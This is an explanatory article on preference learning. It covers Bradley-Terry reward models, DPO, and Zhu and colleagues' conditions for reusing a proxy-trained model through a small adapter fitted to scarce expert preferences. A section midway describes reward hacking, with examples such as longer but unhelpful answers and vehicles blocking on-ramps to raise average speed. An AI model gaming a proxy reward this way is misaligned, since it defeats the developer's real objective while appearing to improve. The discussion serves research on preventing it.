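# Reusing a preference model trained on proxy data by fitting a small adapter to true preferences

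## Many proxy preferences and few true ones

Preference learning is the part of language-model training that uses comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a model is trained to predict such choices. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. True preferences, the comparisons that express what the developer wants, are usually scarce because they take an expert's time. Proxy preferences, which follow a somewhat different standard, are plentiful and cheap to collect.

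*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a medical example. A developer wants a model that answers patients as an experienced doctor would, but has only a few of that doctor's judgements and many from student doctors. Two of the patients are university students in their twenties who wake up with headaches. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a blood test. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model trained on the pooled judgements will answer much like the student doctors, because most of the data comes from them.

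The student doctors' judgements are still useful because they group patients correctly. Like the experienced doctor, the students treat the two headache patients as the same kind of case and put a third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain, in a different group. So they know which details of a complaint matter, and go wrong only in what they recommend for each group. If a model could learn the grouping from the students, it would need the experienced doctor's few judgements only to correct the recommendations. Zhu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) prove that this approach needs fewer expert labels under four conditions on how the two sets of preferences relate.

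### From comparisons to scores

Most preference learning rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the blood test scores 2 and the painkillers score 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so a doctor with these scores picks the blood test 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise that to 95%, and a gap of 0 would lower it to 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison answer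 the same prompt. Preference data therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Training shows it a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has the order backwards by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores apart harder.

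*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives an example of this recipe. OpenAI took a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the model to output a single number instead. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

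Disagreement of that kind is mostly harmless if it is random. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some choices going the other way, and the noise averages out with more labels. But a student doctor's error is systematic, so averaging preserves it. Suppose there are 10,000 student comparisons and 200 expert ones, all between the blood test and the painkillers for the morning headache, and the student doctors choose the blood test 20% of the time and the expert 90%. The loss above is lowest when the model's prediction matches the overall frequency in the data, which is 2,180 out of 10,200, or 21%. The blood test's reward minus the painkillers' is −1.39 for the student doctors, +2.20 for the expert and −1.30 for the pooled model.

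Giving the expert's labels more weight, so that both groups count equally, raises the prediction to 55%, still far from the expert's 90%. The prediction reaches 90% only if the expert's labels get so much weight that the student doctors' 10,000 comparisons contribute nothing. Pooling fails because it treats both groups' labels as noisy measurements of one reward.

### Training a policy without a separate reward model

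A reward model only scores responses. To get a model that writes better ones, RLHF goes on to train a policy, meaning a language model seen as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

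Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy takes the reference policy and multiplies up the responses with high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

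$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. What remains, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the policy's implicit reward. DPO puts it into the same loss that a reward model uses and adjusts the policy's own parameters:

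$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 1% each, and training moves them to 2% and 0.5%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards are +0.35 and −0.35. The gap is 0.69, so the policy implicitly predicts that people prefer the first response two times out of three.

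Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as the usual reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. For reusing proxy data, the equivalence between policies and reward models matters more than these results, because a policy fitted to the student doctors' comparisons encodes their reward just as a reward model would. Zhu and colleagues train policies with DPO throughout, while much of the practical work uses reward models.

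### Representation, head and adapter

A reward model has a large body and a much smaller head. The body is a language model that turns the prompt and response into a vector, typically its internal state at the last token. This vector is called the representation, and its entries are called features. The head is the last layer, which computes the score from the features. It is usually linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A linear head on 4,096 features has 4,096 weights.

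An adapter is a small set of new parameters that the developer fits to true preferences while the reused part of the model stays frozen, meaning that training does not change it. In a reward model the arrangement looks like this:

> prompt and response → body (frozen) → representation → adapter (trained) → score

The simplest adapter is a new linear head that replaces the one trained on proxy preferences. The adapter can also be a small network between the representation and the old head, or a low-rank update, which changes weight matrices inside the body by training far fewer numbers than the matrices contain.

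For a policy, Zhu and colleagues put the adapter in the middle:

> prompt → encoder (frozen) → adapter (trained) → linear map and decoder (frozen) → distribution over responses

The medical example fits this chain quite closely. The encoder sorts patients into kinds of case, which the student doctors do well. The decoder turns an internal code into medical advice, and the student doctors' data can teach it to do so, provided they give every kind of advice to at least one patient. Only the link between case and advice is wrong, and the adapter replaces it. The policy's encoder takes only the prompt as input, whereas the reward model's body takes the prompt and a response, so "representation" means slightly different things in the two settings.

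### Three ways to use the true preferences

Once the true comparisons are in hand, the developer has to decide which parameters they should determine.

| Option | Starting point | What the true preferences update |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a frozen representation | Model trained on proxy preferences | The adapter only |
| Full fine-tuning | Model trained on proxy preferences | All parameters |
| Training from scratch | Base language model with no proxy training | The whole preference model |

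Of the three methods, the adapter relies most on the proxy data. If the student doctors never distinguished morning headaches from evening ones, the frozen representation may not encode the difference, and an adapter that takes only the representation as input cannot restore it. Full fine-tuning can restore it, but lets a few hundred comparisons change billions of parameters. Training from scratch discards everything the proxy data could have taught, including its mistakes. "From scratch" refers only to the preferences, since the base model has normally been pretrained on ordinary text.

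*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that training only a small part of a reward model can be enough. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a linear head on an intermediate layer of a frozen vision-language model. But the frozen model's features come from general pretraining, so this result doesn't show whether features learned from proxy preferences carry over to true ones.

Another way to reuse a proxy is to keep its scores and add a learned correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward function and add a correction learned from preferences. On a set of simulated control tasks, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The result supports the general hope that a wrong objective may need only a small repair, but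 it does not test the adapter, which keeps the proxy's features and can discard its scores.

### Why proxy data alone cannot suffice

All three options need some true preferences. Zhu and colleagues point out that even a very large proxy dataset would not remove this need. In their set-up, the proxy and true datasets have the same prompts and the same way of sampling responses, and differ only in the reward behind the choices. With infinitely many proxy comparisons, one could at best learn the proxy reward perfectly, and the resulting policy would be the best one for the student doctors' reward.

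This is true whatever the training method, because the student doctors would make the same choices whether the experienced doctor favoured blood tests or painkillers, so no analysis of those choices can distinguish the two cases. A developer who knew precisely how the students err could correct for it without asking the expert, but that knowledge is itself information about the true reward, and someone would still have to obtain it.

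In slides for the ICML paper, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a synthetic case that has three possible responses. The proxy policy flattens the true one by dividing its log-probabilities by 5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. If the true policy gives the responses 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy policy gives them about 49%, 31% and 20%. Unlimited proxy data would determine the proxy probabilities exactly but leave the true ones unknown. Even if the developer knows that the two policies differ only by such a flattening, which is about the most favourable case, they still need true data to estimate one number, the divisor of 5.

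A method that trains without true labels can still depend on them elsewhere. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* removes human labels from training but relies on a labelled benchmark to choose which layer the head reads.

Optimising a policy against the proxy moves it towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including responses that score highly only because the proxy is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. For instance, human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and Zhu and colleagues cite work in which models trained on such ratings produce longer answers that are not more helpful. In a driving example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, maximising average speed as a proxy for traffic flow could lead vehicles to block motorway on-ramps.

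*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines reward hacking as any stretch where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only for policies whose true reward has dropped below that of the policy they started from. A policy that has passed its peak true reward but still beats its starting point is therefore hacking the reward only under the broader definition.

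Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured the effect by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised against the proxies. The gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and then declined.

The proxy in that experiment was milder than the one in the medical example. The gold model supplied its labels, so it erred only because its data and capacity were limited, and more labels should help. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that when data is the bottleneck, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies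 the gain by only about 1.4. This progress is slow but towards the right objective, whereas more labels from the student doctors only make the model copy them more exactly.

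## Checking whether a proxy can be reused

Whether the student doctors' labels are worth buying depends on what the two kinds of doctor have in common. Zhu and colleagues specify this in four conditions. If all four hold, the true policy is the proxy policy with one small function inserted. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that fails one of them can still be useful.

The true policy $\pi^\dagger$ is the one a developer would get from unlimited comparisons by the expert, and the proxy policy $\tilde\pi$ is the one they would get from unlimited comparisons by the student doctors. The conditions relate these two ideal policies to each other and don't involve any trained model.

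### The four conditions

A level set of a policy is the set of all prompts to which the policy gives the same distribution over responses. "I have a headache as I wake up" and "I have a morning headache" should belong to one level set, because they are the same complaint in different words. The condition of shared level sets requires both policies to sort prompts into the same groups:

$$\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1) = \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2) \iff \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1) = \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)$$

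Zhu and colleagues expect student doctors to meet this condition, but not crowd workers with no medical background, because basic medical training covers which details of a complaint matter.

The medical example comes close to failing, though, because the expert's advice depends on the time of day and the student's may not. The example has no patient with an evening headache, but if one came in and the student blamed stress again, the student would treat two patients the same way when the expert would treat them differently.

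Image inclusion concerns the answers rather than the grouping. The image of a policy is the set of all response distributions that it gives to any prompt, and the condition is

$$\pi^\dagger(\mathcal X) \subseteq \tilde\pi(\mathcal X)$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of all prompts. If the expert recommends a blood test with probability 90% for a morning headache, there must be some patient for whom the student doctors would also recommend one with probability 90%. That patient may have a quite different complaint. Student doctors can therefore satisfy the condition while matching advice to symptoms badly. Raters who lack the basic concepts of medicine probably can't: someone who has never heard of a lumbar puncture won't prefer it for any patient.

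The third condition, a finite-dimensional encoding, limits how varied the answers can be. The set of all distributions over responses is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of up to 100 tokens, a single distribution has about $10^{470}$ free probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues prove that without a length limit the dimension is infinite. They assume that $D$ numbers are enough to describe any distribution the proxy policy produces. Formally, there is a decoder $\phi$ that turns a point of $V$, a bounded, flat-sided convex solid in $D$ dimensions with $D+1$ corners, into a distribution over responses. The decoder never gives two points the same distribution, its outputs include everything in the two policies' images, and

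$$\frac{1}{L_{\phi^{-1}}}\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert \;\le\; d(\phi(v_1), \phi(v_2)) \;\le\; L_\phi \lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert$$

So nearby codes give similar distributions, and similar distributions have nearby codes. The distance $d$ between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the largest log-ratio over all responses:

$$d(p,q) = \beta \max_y \left|\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right|$$

This choice follows from the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference policy gives the same response probabilities for two prompts, the distance is the largest difference in implicit reward between them. The distance gives rare responses as much weight as common ones. With $\beta = 1$, raising a response's probability from 10% to 90% counts as 2.2, while raising it from 0.001% to 0.1% counts as 4.6.

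Zhu and colleagues find the encoding plausible for medicine because only a small part of all token sequences are sentences, and even fewer are valid medical advice. They expect general question answering to need more dimensions, so a pool of raters who judge everything from poems to tax questions is a worse candidate. Raters with absolute rules violate the condition. Suppose they reject every answer that names a drug when the patient is under 18, but have no such rule for adults. The proxy policy then gives those answers zero probability for a minor and positive probability for an adult. The distance between the two distributions is infinite, and no decoder on a bounded $V$ can produce both.

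The last condition says how fast the true answer may change as the proxy's answer changes. There must be a constant $L$ such that for any two prompts

$$d\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1), \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)\big) \le L \, d\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1), \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

This property is called Lipschitz continuity. It means that the distance between any two of a function's outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between the corresponding inputs. Here the function takes the proxy's distribution for a prompt and returns the true distribution.

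Zhu and colleagues give two medical illustrations. In the first, the student doctor prescribes a dose close to the expert's. In the second, a patient improves and the student changes the prescription by about as much as the expert would. Only the second matches the formula, which compares prompts with each other and does not measure how close the student's dose is to the expert's. If a student gives 50 mg to two patients who should get 48 and 52, both doses are nearly right, but no $L$ is large enough to satisfy the inequality, because the student's two prescriptions are identical and the expert's differ. However, a student who always prescribes double the right dose satisfies it easily.

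Zhu and colleagues name two proxies that break this condition, workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and adversarial raters. However, a perfectly consistent adversarial rater would do no harm. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the rater recommends the blood test with probability 10% wherever the expert would recommend it with probability 90%, and 90% wherever the expert's probability is 10%. Any two patients are then exactly as far apart for the rater as for the expert, so $L = 1$, and the adapter only has to swap the two responses. A pool with equal numbers of these raters and experts would be useless, because on average it would recommend the blood test 50% of the time for every patient.

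### From the conditions to an adapter

The proof starts by taking the proxy policy apart. By the encoding condition, every distribution the proxy policy produces has a code $v$ in $V$. Because $V$ is convex and has $D+1$ corners, each code is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such lists of weights is the $D$-dimensional simplex, $\Delta^D$, which is a line segment for $D = 1$ and a triangle for $D = 2$. Let the encoder $\tau$ turn a prompt into its weights, and let the matrix $\Theta$, whose columns are the corners, turn the weights into a code. Then

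$$\tilde\pi = \phi \circ \Theta \circ \tau$$

where the functions apply from right to left.

The procedure $g = \pi^\dagger \circ \tilde\pi^{-1}$ links the two policies. It takes a distribution that the proxy policy produces, finds all the prompts that receive it, and returns the distribution that the true policy gives those prompts. It has a single answer only if the true policy gives all of those prompts the same distribution, which shared level sets guarantee. If the student doctors gave the same distribution to a morning and an evening headache but the true policy gave them different ones, the procedure would return two answers.

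The link $g$ still works on whole distributions, which are far too large to learn from a few hundred comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore move it into the space of codes:

$$\psi = \phi^{-1} \circ g \circ \phi$$

The function $\psi$ decodes the proxy's code into a distribution, uses $g$ to replace that with the true distribution, and encodes the result. Image inclusion guarantees that the true distribution has a code. The last condition makes $g$ Lipschitz, and the encoding condition makes the decoding and encoding functions Lipschitz. So $\psi$ is Lipschitz too, with a constant of at most $L_{\phi^{-1}} L L_\phi$.

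It remains to express $\psi$ in terms of weights. For each list of weights $p$, one needs new weights $\bar\pi(p)$ that satisfy $\Theta\bar\pi(p) = \psi(\Theta p)$. Several lists can work if $V$ is flatter than the space it sits in, and Zhu and colleagues then take the centre of the set of solutions. If $V$ really has $D$ dimensions, it is itself a simplex and the weights are unique. Either way the true policy becomes

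$$\pi^\dagger = \phi \circ \Theta \circ \bar\pi \circ \tau$$

The encoder, linear map and decoder come from the proxy, and only the adapter $\bar\pi$ is new. This construction defines the adapter only for weights that some prompt receives, but a standard extension theorem lets us define it on the rest of the simplex, possibly with a larger constant.

For example, suppose there are two responses, a blood test and painkillers. Let the code be the probability of a blood test, and let $V$ run from 0.1 to 0.9, so that $D = 1$ and the corners are 0.1 and 0.9. One number, the weight on the upper corner, then describes each patient.

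| Patient | Student doctor's probability of a blood test | Weight before the adapter | Weight after the adapter | Expert's probability of a blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening headache | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Morning headache | 20% | 0.125 | 1 | 90% |
| Pale and exhausted | 90% | 1 | 1 | 90% |

The student doctors are slightly more likely to order a blood test for a morning headache than for an evening one, and the adapter turns this difference into a large one. The decoder can already produce a 90% recommendation, because the student doctors make one for the pale patient.

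Under the theorem, a suitable adapter exists for any encoder, linear map and decoder that meet the encoding condition and together reproduce the proxy policy. A developer therefore doesn't have to recover a uniquely correct representation from the proxy data.

### Which parts of the conditions matter

The small case violates the condition of shared level sets because the expert gives the morning headache and the pale patient the same distribution, while the student doctor gives them different ones. The adapter still works because it can map two different weights to the same value.

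If the proxy policy treats two prompts alike, the true policy must too, because otherwise the adapter would have to give two outputs for one input. The proof does not use the converse, that the proxy policy must treat two prompts alike whenever the true policy does. For example, if a student doctor advises a 25-year-old differently from a 23-year-old for no good reason, the adapter can learn to ignore the distinction. Learning this uses some of the expert's labels, but the proxy is still usable.

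The paper's wording of this condition can mislead. Zhu and colleagues introduce it by saying that prompts with the same true distribution also have the same proxy distribution. Their formula also includes the converse, which is the only half their proof needs. Their later slides drop the unnecessary half and list three conditions instead of four. The first is the Lipschitz inequality, which already implies the converse, because if the proxy distance between two prompts is zero, the true distance must be zero as well.

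For language models, the inequality is also the more informative test. A trained model almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same distribution, so it satisfies the necessary half of the level-set condition almost automatically. The inequality holds for any finite set of prompts if the proxy gives each one a different distribution and $L$ is large enough, so the useful information is how large $L$ has to be.

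In the table, the student doctor's distributions for the two headaches are 0.69 apart (with $\beta = 1$) and the expert's are 2.2 apart, so $L$ is about 3. Now suppose the student doctor ordered a blood test for 19.5% of evening headaches instead of 10%, against the same 20% for morning ones. The student's distributions would be only 0.025 apart, and $L$ would have to be at least 87. The information is still there in principle, but a developer who wanted to detect the difference directly would need about 100,000 judgements on each patient.[^1]

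A model can do better by pooling similar patients, but the adapter still magnifies any errors in the representation. Those errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of proxy labels, so if the adapter magnifies them ten times as much, the same accuracy requires about a hundred times as many proxy labels. A large $L$ also increases the number of true labels required in Zhu and colleagues' bounds.

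An adapter can exist even when image inclusion fails. The adapter can only choose among distributions the decoder can produce, so the true distributions must lie within the decoder's range, but they need not all occur in the proxy policy. Image inclusion is still useful because it guarantees that every decoder that reproduces the proxy policy perfectly can also produce every true distribution, which is hard to guarantee in any other way. Without it, two decoders may fit the proxy data equally well while only one of them can express the expert's true preferences.

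The shape of $V$ matters least. Zhu and colleagues use a simplex, a convex solid with $D+1$ corners, because it makes their later counting argument easier, and they note that one can extend other well-behaved sets of codes to a simplex. The finite dimension of $V$ does matter, because the reduction in true labels depends on $D$ being small.

### A proxy with weaker preferences

The 2024 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and Zhu and colleagues wrote there that an empirical evaluation was under way. The conditions can be tried on a three-response example from their slides, which they call tempered softmax. Each prompt is a list of five random numbers. The true policy reduces the list to a single number, so $D = 1$, and then turns that number into probabilities. The proxy policy divides the true log-probabilities by 5 and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. True probabilities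 of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. The responses keep their order, but the log-ratio between the first two falls from 1.25 to 0.25. Multiplying the proxy's log-probabilities by 5 and rescaling restores the true probabilities exactly.

This kind of flattening is probably common. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who share the expert's priorities but apply them less consistently have the expert's rewards divided by a constant. If the constant is 5, they prefer a response 61% of the time when the expert would prefer it 90% of the time. If the reference policy gives all responses equal probability, the resulting proxy policy is the tempered policy.

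The Lipschitz inequality holds here with $L$ at most 10. Undoing the division contributes a factor of 5, and rescaling the probabilities at most doubles it. In the slides, Zhu and colleagues state that the example also satisfies image inclusion and the encoding condition. A short argument, not theirs, shows that it cannot satisfy both.

Let $M$ be the largest log-ratio between the probabilities of two responses under the true policy, over all prompts. The proxy policy's largest log-ratio is $M/5$. Image inclusion requires every true distribution to be a proxy distribution too, so $M \le M/5$, which means $M$ is either zero or infinite. The encoding condition rules out an infinite $M$, because a decoder that is Lipschitz on a bounded $V$ can only produce distributions within a finite distance of one another. So $M$ is zero, and the true policy gives every response the same probability whatever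 the prompt.

In the following example, the range of $s$, the single number that the policy computes from the prompt, determines which condition fails. The true probabilities are proportional to $0.7^s$, $0.2^s$ and $0.1^s$, and the proxy policy uses $s/5$ in place of $s$. If $s$ runs from 0 to 1, the true policy ranges from equal probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The proxy policy never gives any response more than 41%, so image inclusion fails. If $s$ can take any value, both policies cover the same set of distributions and image inclusion holds. However, the probability of the preferred response can then get arbitrarily close to 1, so the distances grow without limit and the encoding condition fails.

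An adapter can still repair the bounded version, which is more realistic. The proxy's codes lie between 0 and 0.2, and the adapter multiplies them by 5. The decoder then has to work on codes between 0.2 and 1, which the proxy policy never uses. A decoder with the softmax formula built in handles them correctly, because the same three numbers determine its output everywhere. A flexible neural network might output anything for those codes. The range of codes $V$ also has to extend beyond the proxy's codes, because if the developer fits it tightly around them, the adapter cannot go above 41%.

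A simpler remedy may be to train the proxy policy with a smaller $\beta$. A policy trained with DPO depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so making $\beta$ five times smaller would undo the flattening. A developer who does not know the factor could choose a still smaller $\beta$. The proxy policy would then be sharper than the true one, which in this example brings the true distributions back inside the range that the decoder has learned. This works if the raters are merely inconsistent, but not if they never prefer some of the responses the expert wants.

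### Questions to ask about a rater pool

Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers can use the conditions to decide how to collect feedback. The conditions concern ideal policies, so developers cannot observe them directly, but they can test much of what the conditions require in a pilot study before paying for a full dataset.

1. Do the raters notice the differences that change the expert's answer? The expert can write pairs of prompts that look similar but need different advice, such as a morning and an evening headache. The raters then compare the same two responses under both prompts. If they prefer the blood test 40% of the time for one patient and 20% for the other, about 80 judgements per patient will usually reveal the difference. Thirty pairs give a 96% chance of including at least one missed distinction if the pool misses one in ten. That comes to 4,800 cheap judgements. A pool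 that misses important distinctions is a poor purchase, however many labels it offers.

2. How strongly do they react? The expert should judge some of the same pairs, so that the developer can compare the shifts in log-odds. A move from 20% to 40% is a shift of about 1.0, and an expert's move from 10% to 90% is a shift of 4.4, so the adapter would have to stretch this difference more than fourfold. Pairs with a much larger ratio show where the proxy labels carry little usable information.

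3. Is there a prompt for which the raters prefer each kind of answer the expert gives? The developer can list the expert's distinct recommendations and look for a case in which the pool favours each one. Weak preferences for the right answers suggest flattening, which is repairable. If the raters never favour a lumbar puncture for anyone, the decoder has to learn when and how to recommend one from somewhere else.

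4. Do they apply one standard? Several raters should judge the same comparisons, and some should judge them twice. Raters who agree with their own earlier choices but not with one another are following different standards, and averaging may erase distinctions that each of them makes. Recording who gave each judgement lets the developer separate the groups later.

5. Do they follow rules that allow no exceptions? The instructions to raters often contain some, such as rejecting any answer without a disclaimer. A rule that applies to every prompt does little damage to the encoding, but one that applies to only some prompts can produce the infinite distances described earlier. It is usually easier to enforce such a rule separately than to have the raters express it through their preferences.

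6. Will they see the same kinds of prompts and responses as the expert? The theory assumes that the two datasets differ only in the reward behind the choices. If the students judge short textbook cases and the expert judges long messages from real patients, the pilot should use the patients' messages, since these are what the adapter will have to work with.

[^1]: This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same standard gives the figure of 80 judgements per patient for the pilot study.

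## Training the shared representation on proxy preferences

If the pilot study goes well, the developer can buy the student doctors' labels in bulk and train on them. The aim is to learn a representation that a small adapter can reuse later. A model that predicts the students' choices perfectly may still lack such a representation, because it can discard features that the expert's choices depend on. How much of this information the model keeps depends largely on whether the proxy data express one objective or several.

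### What to train and what to keep

A reward model for this stage has the form

$$\tilde r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

where the body $h$ outputs the features and $w$ is the head's list of weights. Training fits both to the proxy comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer then freezes the body and usually discards the head, since its weights express the students' priorities.

Zhu and colleagues instead train the encoder, linear map and decoder of their policy, $\phi \circ \Theta \circ \tau$, with the DPO loss on the proxy comparisons, and keep all three. They keep the last layers because these contain what the model has learned about writing medical advice, which it could not learn from a few hundred expert labels.

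This stage also fixes $D$, the number of dimensions in the policy's code. If $D$ is too small, the encoder merges patients whom the expert would treat differently, and if it is too large, the adapter has more to learn from the expert's labels. A reasonable rule is to raise $D$ until the loss on held-out proxy comparisons stops falling. The DPO loss does not limit how fast the decoder's output can change with the code, so the architecture or an added penalty has to enforce that part of the encoding condition.

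### One reward determines one direction

Suppose $k$ features, $f(x,y)$, capture everything that matters about a response, and every objective is a weighted sum of them. In the medical case, suppose there are two features: how well the advice rules out dangerous causes and how quickly it relieves symptoms. The student doctors give these weights of 1 and 3, so their reward is $a \cdot f$ with $a = (1,3)$. The expert's weights are $b = (3,1)$.

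With unlimited proxy data, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces every difference in the students' reward between two responses to the same prompt:

$$w \cdot \Delta h = a \cdot \Delta f$$

A body that outputs the single number $a \cdot f$ achieves this, but it can give the same value to responses that the expert rates differently. For example, a referral to a neurologist has features $(3,0)$ and a nap has features $(0,1)$. The students' reward is 3 for both, while the expert's is 9 for the referral and 1 for the nap. Because the body outputs the same value for both responses, no head on top of it can separate them, however many expert labels the developer collects.

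The gradient shows why proxy training gives the model no reason to preserve anything else. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the rater's actual choice, the derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred response's features is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h(x,y_w)} = -(1-p)\,w$$

It has the opposite sign for the rejected response. Each comparison therefore moves the features along the head's direction, $w$. Features at right angles to $w$ change only because the body's parameters are shared.

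In practice, a reward model's representation rarely collapses to a single dimension. The model starts as a pretrained language model with thousands of features, and a short training run may leave most of them usable. A new head can then work well, but largely because of pretraining, since the proxy labels guarantee only one direction in the representation.

### Several objectives determine a subspace

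Now let there be $m$ proxy objectives, for instance the preferences of student doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The developer trains one body with a separate head for each. Stack the objectives' true weights as the rows of a matrix $A$, with $m$ rows and $k$ columns, and the learned heads as the rows of $W$. At the minimum of the combined loss,

$$W \Delta h = A \Delta f$$

If the rows of $A$ span all $k$ dimensions, any new objective $b$ is a combination of them, so $b = A^\top c$ for some list of coefficients $c$. Then

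$$b \cdot \Delta f = c^\top A \Delta f = c^\top W \Delta h = (W^\top c) \cdot \Delta h$$

The last expression is a linear head on the learned features, so a new head can represent any objective that is a linear combination of the $k$ features, including objectives that no proxy rater holds. If the rows span fewer than $k$ dimensions, a new head can represent only objectives within their span.

In the example, suppose the nurses' weights are $(2,1)$. Both groups are wrong about medicine, but their rewards together determine the expert's reward, which is 1.6 times the nurses' reward minus 0.2 times the students'. The nurses' reward is 6 for the referral and 1 for the nap, and the formula gives the correct expert rewards of 9 and 1.

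One reason to keep the proxy heads after training is that their $m$ scores already contain the whole guaranteed subspace. With three proxy heads, an adapter that combines their scores has three weights to fit, compared with 4,096 for a new head on a 4,096-dimensional representation.

Even when there are enough objectives, errors are magnified if the objectives are nearly parallel. If the nurses' weights were $(1.1, 3)$, the developer could isolate the first feature only by subtracting the students' score from the nurses' and multiplying the difference by 10, which would also multiply the errors in both scores by 10. Task diversity is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the smallest singular value of $A$. The smaller this value, the more errors are magnified in some direction. Raters who all follow the same rubric contribute only one direction, however many of them there are.

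A developer can estimate this before collecting any expert labels by scoring a common set of comparisons with every proxy head and computing the correlation matrix of the score gaps. With five proxies, the eigenvalues of that matrix sum to 5. If the largest is 4.7, the proxies amount to little more than one objective. Noise can also produce small eigenvalues, so it helps to repeat the calculation with heads trained on a different half of the labels and count only the directions that reappear.

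### Why one proxy policy can be enough

Zhu and colleagues use a single proxy, which may seem to contradict this argument. The difference is that they reuse the policy's whole distribution over responses. For one patient, a policy that chooses among 50 kinds of advice specifies 49 independent log-ratios. In the linear case, one can write each of them as

$$\log \frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_0 \mid x)} = u(x) \cdot v(y)$$

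where $y_0$ is some fixed response and $u(x)$ is a list of $D$ features of the patient. Each response $y$ then does the work of a separate objective. If the vectors $v(y)$ span $D$ dimensions, the distribution determines all of the patient's features, up to a linear change of coordinates.

For example, the student doctors may choose a blood test, painkillers and rest with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% for one patient, and 10%, 20% and 70% for another. Painkillers are twice as likely as a blood test in both cases, so the difference between the students' rewards for these two options is the same for both patients. Rescaling the reward therefore predicts the same expert preference between them for both patients. An adapter that takes the full distribution as input can predict different preferences, because it can also use how often the students recommend rest.

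A reward model fitted to the same labels contains the same information, but its head works on one response at a time and never receives the full list of scores.

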